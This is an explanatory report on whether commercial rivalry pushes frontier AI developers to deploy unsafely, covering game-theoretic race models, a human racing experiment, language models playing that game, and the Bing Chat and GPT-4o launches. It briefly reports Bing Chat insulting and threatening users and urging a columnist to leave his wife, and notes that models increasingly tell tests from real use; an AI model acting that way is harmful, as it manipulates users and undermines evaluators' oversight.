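# Whether competition makes AI developers deploy unsafely, and whether their own safety staff want regulation

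## The two questions and what would count as evidence

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability currently available. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and many people who work on AI policy worry that this rivalry makes them careless, with each company testing less or releasing models sooner because the others do, or because it expects them to. This is usually called a race to the bottom. People who raise this worry often also claim that the engineers and researchers inside these companies, especially those who work on safety, want governments to set rules. Both claims are empirical, but they are hard to check because companies rarely explain in public why they chose a launch date, and nobody keeps a record of what each safety researcher thinks about legislation.

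### The companies and their money

The best-known frontier developers are the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind division builds Gemini. According to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026), SpaceX and Meta had joined the top developers by August 2026, and cost-conscious customers were turning to the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Employees and journalists tend to call all these companies "labs".

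OpenAI sells subscriptions to consumers, products to businesses, and model access to programmers who build on it. It added advertising in 2026, and by the end of August ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue*, 2026). According to press reports relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, total revenue was roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, a figure that scales up a recent period's revenue to twelve months. The company reportedly expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, and investors cover the difference.

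Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, surpassing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its leases and other contracts commit it to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies with a legal purpose beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

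### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train a model on it, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with examples and with rewards for good answers, adjusting and testing it until they are satisfied. Next, they build the model into a usable product, for instance by adding a filter that blocks harmful requests. They then deploy the product, and afterwards they monitor and update it. In practice, the stages overlap a good deal.

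Meanwhile, evaluators may test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into computer systems unaided. Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether to limit the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, release to selected users and access through the developer's own servers among the options. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is the hardest choice to undo, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

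Developers usually also use their models inside the company, often before releasing them to the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define an internally deployed model as one that does research, generates training data, runs evaluations or maintains core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research, introduce weaknesses into code or spoil the training data of its successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a similar warning from Anthropic to investors, that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

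Outsiders see very little of how AI companies use their models internally. When a public product misbehaves, users notice and complain, and the company often responds. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals. Any record of unsafe deployment will therefore be heavily skewed towards public launches, whatever companies do with unreleased models.

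Readers can do some checking with two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the earliest detailed frameworks, and that sixteen companies then committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to evaluating severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The policies differ in substance. A later edition of METR's survey describes NVIDIA and Cohere as emphasising risks in particular fields of use, and xAI and Magic as relying on numerical test scores. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Since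 the framework is published before the launch and the card with it, a reader can compare the two and look for promised tests that are missing from the card.

### Why waiting can cost more than an accident

Suppose a woman runs a delivery business with one van. On Monday the brakes feel soft, and the garage can't look at them until Wednesday. Driving for those two days carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious crash, which would do $3 million of harm, mostly to other people. She would bear $200,000 of that through the van, a fine and higher insurance premiums. The expected cost of driving is therefore $200 for her and $3,000 for everyone, including her.

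A courier whose van has bad brakes will park it if her customer can wait until Wednesday, because the delay loses her perhaps $100. If another courier is ready to take the job on Monday, she drives, because parking the van would lose her the whole $1,200 fee. The brakes are equally bad in both cases, but the competitor raises the amount she loses by waiting. She bears all of that loss, while strangers bear most of the risk if she drives.

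A frontier developer that delays a model likewise bears all the resulting losses, including lost sales, expensive chips earning nothing, and any first-mover advantage (the extra reward for releasing before a rival), while harm from a serious accident would spread across the public. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, argues that developers take most of the reward from success without bearing most of the harm from failure. Insurance may not close this gap. In the passage Nolan quotes from its prospectus, Anthropic warned that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry.

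Even safeguards that cause no delay have a drawback, because a filter that stops hackers will sometimes also stop paying customers with legitimate tasks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned users that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised that its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Fewer interventions may mean that a filter is more accurate or that it is weaker, and customers can't tell which from the number alone.

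But the company's own share of the harm is well above zero. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a comment that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, because the public and regulators would turn against them. In the van example, once the owner's share of the cost of a crash passes $1.2 million, she parks the van whatever her competitor does. So the argument from incentives shows how competition could lead to unsafe deployment, but we need evidence to tell whether it did in a given case.

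### What would show that competition was the cause

Unsafe deployment means releasing a system to the public, or using it inside the company, with less testing or weaker safeguards than the developer's own policy or its responsible staff called for. A deployment can be unsafe in this sense even if it harms no one. Judging each company by its own standards avoids an argument over how much testing is enough in general, but it also means that a company with a lax policy and staff who do not object can deploy almost anything without meeting the definition.

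To blame competition for an unsafe deployment, one needs to establish three things:

1. Rivalry changed the timing or the safeguards. Because of what a competitor did, or seemed about to do, the company moved a date, shortened a test or dropped a protection.
2. The result fell below the developer's own standard, in its written policy or in the judgement of the staff responsible.
3. A developer without that rival would have acted differently.

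Competition can affect a deployment without making it unsafe. For example, a company that has finished its tests may launch on Tuesday instead of Friday to spoil a competitor's announcement. A company may also break its own policy for reasons unrelated to competition, such as skipping a promised test because the only person who could run it was ill.

Messages or testimony from the time can link a changed launch date to a rival's plans, and comparing a company's framework with its system card can reveal a missed test. It is much harder to show what the company would have done without the rival, because nobody can rerun the launch. Even if there were an email reading "we must beat them to it", a promise to investors might have forced the same date. The best available substitutes are to compare the company with itself in a period when it had no close competitor, or to run an experiment in which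 the researcher controls how much rivalry people face. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilizational risk, similarly argues that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects need to be established in the setting under study.

At least four other explanations could account for the same facts. The company's leaders may have been overconfident, and would have thought the tests were good enough even without competitors. They may also have been unaware of the risk, which is plausible because the tests are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before deployment do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A written warning that managers read and overrode would rule out ignorance but not overconfidence.

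Ordinary revenue pressure is harder to separate from competition. A monopolist with large bills would also want to sell early, and observers disagree about how strong that pressure is. Ortutay describes Anthropic as unprofitable under standard accounting rules and likely to run through its cash quickly if it could not raise more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion on hand before the share sale and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz attributed an $80 billion accounting loss to the rising value of the company's own stock. Rivals also cause some of the revenue pressure by taking customers. The evidence would point to competition in particular if a decision followed a rival's move when the company's finances had not changed.

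States also compete with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes American companies and policymakers who fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.) A company can face both kinds of rivalry at once, but they call for different remedies. An American law could slow every developer in the United States without slowing Chinese ones.

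### Whose opinion, and about which rules

Safety staff are the employees whose job is to study, test for or reduce the risks of AI systems. They are a small part of the workforce, and their views probably differ from those of a salesperson or a chip engineer, partly because they see the test results. Many also took the job because they already worried about AI, so their concern doesn't come only from what they learned there. Those who lose faith in the company may resign, leaving behind colleagues who are more contented with it and less free to talk.

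"Regulation" covers at least six kinds of rule, and they would act on a race in different ways.

| Kind of rule | What it involves | What it would change for competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers report their tests, risks and safeguards to a regulator or the public | Outsiders can see some of the cut corners |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers may not punish staff who report dangers | Staff can expose what the company leaves out |
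| Mandatory testing | Developers must run certain tests before release or internal use | All developers under the law face the same minimum |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm their systems cause | The company's own share of an accident grows |
| Licensing | Developers need official approval to build or release a model | A regulator decides when the testing is enough |
| Pacing | Governments control the speed of frontier development across companies and countries | Rivals slow down together |

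California's law SB 53 includes a fairly mild disclosure requirement. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers must assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and send the state quarterly summaries. *Certified Safe* sets out a far stronger measure, a form of licensing called approval regulation. A safety researcher could sensibly want disclosure but oppose licensing, perhaps because she fears regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to burden smaller rivals. If asked only whether she supports regulation, she would say yes, and an advocate of licensing could then cite her answer as support for licensing.

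### Letters, surveys and interviews

An open letter records who was willing to sign a particular text in public. Imagine a company with 3,000 employees, 100 of them safety staff, and a letter that 150 employees sign, 50 of whom work on safety. A newspaper could report that half the safety staff signed or that 5% of all employees did. The other 2,850 employees may disagree, fear for their jobs, or not have read the letter. Drafters also choose words that many people can accept, so two signatories may have different laws in mind. These limits apply to any open letter, including the July 2026 staff statement on pacing AI development. In one respect, a signature is stronger evidence than an anonymous answer, because signing may harm the signatory's position at work.

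A survey can estimate what share of a group holds a view if the researchers define the group, reach a fair sample of it and get enough replies. Anonymity makes it easier for respondents to be candid. The results also depend heavily on the wording of the questions and on the group surveyed. A poll of people who publish AI research, for example, covers many who have never worked at a frontier developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study with 272 participants. In a Delphi study, a panel answers, sees how the others answered and then answers again. The result is the considered judgement of a panel of experts, not the opinion of safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

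Interviews can show why researchers support or oppose regulation. An interviewer with an hour for each of twenty participants can ask which law a researcher means, what would change her mind, and whether she would still want the law if it bound her employer but not a competitor abroad. But twenty people who agreed to talk cannot show what percentage of the whole workforce holds a view, even if all twenty share it.

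## What race models and a behavioural experiment show

Because nobody can rerun a real launch without a rival, researchers model a simplified race, change the number of competitors, and calculate what each company would do. Several groups have built such models with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. These models can show that competition would lead sensible companies to cut safety under stated conditions, but not whether real companies meet those conditions.

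### A lead makes safety cheaper

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose s = 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

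A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. In commercial terms, enmity is high when the winner takes the whole market and low when the runner-up can still make a good profit.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just below s − 0.2. It then succeeds with probability of about s − 0.2, and success is worth 1 to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the runner-up's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.

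Undercutting therefore benefits the runner-up only if s − 0.2 is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > 0.2/e. While the leader's safety is above that level, the runner-up undercuts it, the leader reduces its own safety to regain the lead, and the runner-up undercuts it again. They stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.2/e. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

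| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff if it stays behind | Runner-up's payoff if it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader gives up just enough safety to make undercutting pointless. The lead is the same in every row, but the chance of disaster ranges from 80% to zero, depending on how much the runner-up minds losing.

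A bigger lead has the same effect as lower enmity. If the leader were 0.4 ahead instead of 0.2, with e = 1, it could double its safety and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. A company with a long lead can run tests that would make it lose the race if a rival were close. A follower that catches up makes the leader less careful, even if the follower never releases anything.

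But the leader in this model always spends its lead on safety, because it gains nothing by finishing earlier than necessary. A real company earns money from each month of earlier release, so it might use its lead to release sooner instead. The model also has only one race, with one prize and a disaster that is equally bad for every team. Frontier developers release a new AI system every few months, and most failures so far have been survivable for the company and everyone else.

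Companies might also lower enmity by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a promise by each company to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. If the companies pledge half of those profits to causes they all value as highly as their own success, losing the race is half as bad for each company as before. Enmity in effect falls from 1 to 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, and companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous.

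### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, µ, to see what happens on average. With a high ceiling, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions. When the ceiling is near 0, the teams are so evenly matched that whoever skips the most precautions wins, and no team takes any. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for a ceiling of 2 and enmity of 1.

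| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk mainly by shrinking the lead. The average gap between the best and second-best team is two thirds with two teams and one third with five.

Adding teams can lower the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With a ceiling of 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

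More surprisingly, the rows of the table show that knowing capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has to go by average odds. Cutting its safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with a ceiling of 2 and enmity of 1, s is 1, which is full safety. Once the teams learn their capabilities, those in a close race start to undercut each other on safety, while those far ahead can't become any safer because they were already taking every precaution.

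Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they would need for an agreement. When enmity between teams and the ceiling on capability are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. It would therefore be rash to conclude that AI companies should hide their progress from each other.

### Why a competitor might be careful, or wait

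In the 2013 model, safety precautions only slow a team down, but in an ordinary market they can also win business. A hospital choosing software to draft discharge letters may pay more for a system with a good safety record, and a developer may take precautions to protect its reputation. Liability adds a direct cost if a product hurts somebody. In Armstrong's terms, precautions would then raise a team's score as well as lower it, and if the increase were large enough, the safest company would win.

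Bova and colleagues report that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield compared AI with several other industries in 2019 and still found legal and economic reasons for AI companies to cut corners on expensive safety standards. Customers are a weak check on harm to other people. A hospital has much less reason to drop a system that otherwise works well but helps a stranger build a weapon than one that muddles the hospital's letters. Reputation is also a weak check if buyers can't tell a careful company from a careless one until something goes wrong.

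Competition can also give a company a reason to wait and let a rival make the mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or in the next period, without knowing if it is safe. A firm that releases now finds out whether its product is safe from what happens, and can withdraw an unsafe one after one period of harm. A firm that waits can run private tests, which may or may not reveal a danger. A safe product earns a profit of 1 per period if it is alone on the market, and two firms on the market share that profit. If one firm released first, it keeps more than half the market when the other follows.

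In an example with invented numbers, two firms' products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 20%. An unsafe release costs 4.5 in liability, which the firms split if both have released. Releasing now therefore loses 0.1 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5). If private tests would show for certain by the next period whether the products are safe, the firms' combined payoff would be highest if both waited.

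Now suppose an early firm would keep 65% of the market instead of 50%. The extra share is worth 0.15 in the next period if the product is safe, or 0.12 on average. Because 0.12 is more than 0.1, each firm releases early whatever the other does. Each then expects a profit of 0.35 over the two periods, but would expect 0.40 if both waited.

If the early firm would keep only 60% of the market, its head start is worth 0.08, and it would not release early alone. It would release early if it expected its rival to, because the two firms would then share the initial loss, at 0.05 each. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by the fear of missing out. The race starts only if each firm expects the other to release early, so a believable promise to wait could prevent it. If the early firm would keep 55%, the head start is worth 0.04 and both firms wait.

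Choi and colleagues also find that firms can release too little. When private tests are poor and the products are very alike, each firm can learn almost everything it wants to know from the other's release without releasing its own product, so each would like the other to go first. Sometimes neither releases, or only one does, although their combined profit would be higher if both did. For a given head start, as the chance that the product is unsafe rises, firms first release prematurely, then release too little, and finally don't release early at all, which they would have agreed on anyway.

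"Too little" here refers to the firms' own profits. Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do great harm to society, everyone is best off if neither firm releases early, unless the later period counts for much more than the earlier one.

The model also gives an exact rule for liability. A firm with no rival chooses the release date that is best for society if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If customers gain 2 for every 1 the firm makes in profit, the firm receives a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. With two firms, this rule is no longer enough, because whoever releases first still benefits from a head start. The calculation also relies on the harm ending when the firm withdraws the product. This is realistic for a faulty chatbot on the company's own servers, but much less so for model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

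### The size of the market and the reward for arriving first

The number of competitors matters in another way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable, and that an unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe that would hit every firm, including any that had dropped out.

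When more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that left the race would still suffer from any catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". On this account, a chief executive who warns about AI while building it need not be a hypocrite, and might sincerely want rules that slow everyone down.

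Whether restricting resources such as computing power is wise also depends on the critical number. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. In a small market they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its research. In a crowded market they make it more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it in a small one. Working out whether today's market is above or below the critical number would require figures for the prize and the danger, and estimates of the danger differ enormously.

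Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much competition speeds up AI developers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Slower progress allows more safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

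In the main version of Gan's model, three racing developers each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule instead sets the same research share for all three, at the level that is best for the companies jointly, they finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

The racing figures, 18 months and 75%, are inputs, though. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the reward for arriving early until three competing developers would choose to go that fast. Only the 69 months and the 6% are results, and they depend on those assumptions. Gan presents all these numbers as an illustration and also runs a version that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these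 do not assume development at full speed. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no reward for arriving early makes developers in the model choose the assumed racing speed.

In Gan's model, developers go faster than they would jointly choose to for two reasons. First, a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to become the commercial leader, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three companies, but each company's own research causes only a third of the danger, so slowing down can reduce only that third.

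Gan measures these forces by calculating how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer accepts it. He expresses danger as cumulative hazard, where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.0025, just enough to offset receiving the profits a month later. A racing developer that controls a third of the danger needs three times as much, 0.0075. The prize raises the requirement by another 0.075, to about 0.083, which is 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

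It is tempting to conclude that the prize explains nearly everything, but the answer depends on which force one removes first.

| Force removed first | Chance of catastrophe at the start | After removing one force | After removing both | Part of the fall due to the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prize for arriving early | 75% | 12% | 6% | 91% |
| The shared hazard | 75% | 33% | 6% | 39% |

The prize and the shared hazard multiply each other's effects, so the prize's share of the gap depends on which of the two is removed first. A developer that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. In the version that starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%, so the shared hazard explains more of the gap than the prize does. The "over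 ninety percent" in the paper's abstract is correct for one order of removal and one assumption about the danger.

Adding competitors raises the chance of catastrophe in this model too. Two developers devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Three devote 50%, and four devote the maximum of 95%, which raises the chance to 81%.

In Gan's model, requiring all developers to spend 25% of their computing power on safety makes them race faster, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also limits their speed, the same amount of safety work lowers the chance to 4%. Gan concludes that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

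The models give different predictions about what happens if a single company slows down. According to the University of Chicago article, rivals should respond to a believable commitment by slowing down as well, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, if one developer cuts its research to the jointly best level, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry achieves 27% of the safety gain that a common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals may respond to a little restraint by speeding up. So whether one cautious company makes its competitors more cautious depends on the size of the prize relative to what each company already stands to lose.

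Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its research findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, because any extra speed would benefit rivals equally, so all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader takes no precautions when its lead is zero, because a team that is level with its rival can still win by being less careful. Real publication would be slower and less complete than Gan assumes, and developers in other countries would read it too.

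In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace. Firms trying to hold each other to a slower pace need to see what the others are doing. Information plays a different role in Armstrong's model, where teams run a single race and have no agreement to check.

All these models assume that companies know the odds and calculate correctly, so they leave out overconfidence, one of the main competing explanations for an unsafe launch. They also measure safety against what the companies would choose jointly, not against a company's own policy. A company could therefore keep every promise in its safety framework and still be racing in Gan's sense.

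### People in a race for a small prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company racing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned a player more that round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied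 split the prize.

At the end of the race, only the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, in the group with a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But after the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choices of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

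The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, so people did respond to risk to some extent. But other differences between the groups may have affected the result, because the researchers recruited this group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum.

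The best-known finding is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. It comes from an exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the data are in. The coefficient is 0.607, which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves, when the gap in the race was average. In the preregistered regression, the same effect is less than half as large (0.28) and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

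The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. The pattern disappears after a player's own Unsafe choice.

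A researcher who looks at enough patterns will find some by chance, so exploratory findings need to be confirmed with a new group of participants. Players may also have responded to rivals as they did for different reasons: they felt forced to keep up, wanted to retaliate, or noticed from the other player's results that Unsafe paid better. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the association as cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

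Every participant had a rival, which is the experiment's biggest limitation as evidence on whether competition makes developers careless. The experiment varied the danger but not the competition, so its results can't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a rival.

Even if the result were confirmed, it would be weak direct evidence about companies. The participants were individuals who played for about twenty minutes, for a bonus of at most £5, against a stranger they would never meet again. They knew the exact odds of a setback, which a frontier developer doesn't. The setback could hurt only the player, whereas a serious AI accident would hurt mostly people outside the company. A developer also has lawyers, investors, a reputation and safety staff who may object. Some of these differences would make a company more careful than the players and others less, and the experiment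 can't show their net effect. It does suggest checking the record of real companies for developers that relaxed their safeguards soon after a rival did.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

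The models also differed in what their choices depended on. Pham and colleagues statistically predicted each player's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players mattered most. So the rules of the game don't force every player to answer Unsafe with Unsafe.

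When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk had made almost no difference to their choices.

Such players also may not always understand the race. The researchers gave a comprehension test to a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The seven models compared with people did not take this test, and some are far more capable, so they might well have done better.

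Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which comes closer to testing whether more competitors increase the danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady rise that most of the formal models predict. But the payoffs in each round also change with the number of players, so these races don't isolate the effect of an extra competitor either.

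## The launch of GPT-4o in 2024 and its consequences

Microsoft's Bing Chat was an early example of an AI release aimed at a rival. Microsoft unveiled the search assistant, which ran on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, hoped Google would have to respond, and told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Within days, users published long conversations in which the chatbot produced insults and threats. One, with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, included declarations of love and advice to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. Because Microsoft added the limit within ten days, it could probably have launched with it if it had known about the problem.

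### A week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. Google's annual developer conference opened the next day, as Google had announced in March.

In summer 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressure to hurry through the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The Post attributed this to three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week although employees complained.

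OpenAI confirmed part of this account. A representative of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the evaluations took a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed so that it could start as soon as it had the model, and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, that there would be little time to analyse them. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

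In April the representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, because OpenAI could then respond to a bad result by releasing a somewhat weaker model instead of calling off the launch. But the plan also suggests that the leaders regarded the date as fixed, and it could help only if a week of testing was long enough to find the problem.

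### What OpenAI tested for

OpenAI published its risk ratings for GPT-4o on 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered four kinds of danger at the time, and a model's overall rating was its worst rating on any of them. OpenAI could release a model only if that overall rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

| Danger | Rating | Main finding |
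|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Low | Solved 19% of hacking puzzles at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
| Biological threats | Low | Did not help people enough to reach the medium threshold |
| Acting autonomously | Low | Failed all 100 attempts at copying itself and surviving without human help |
| Persuasion | Medium, narrowly | Changed political opinions more than professional writers did in 3 of 12 comparisons |

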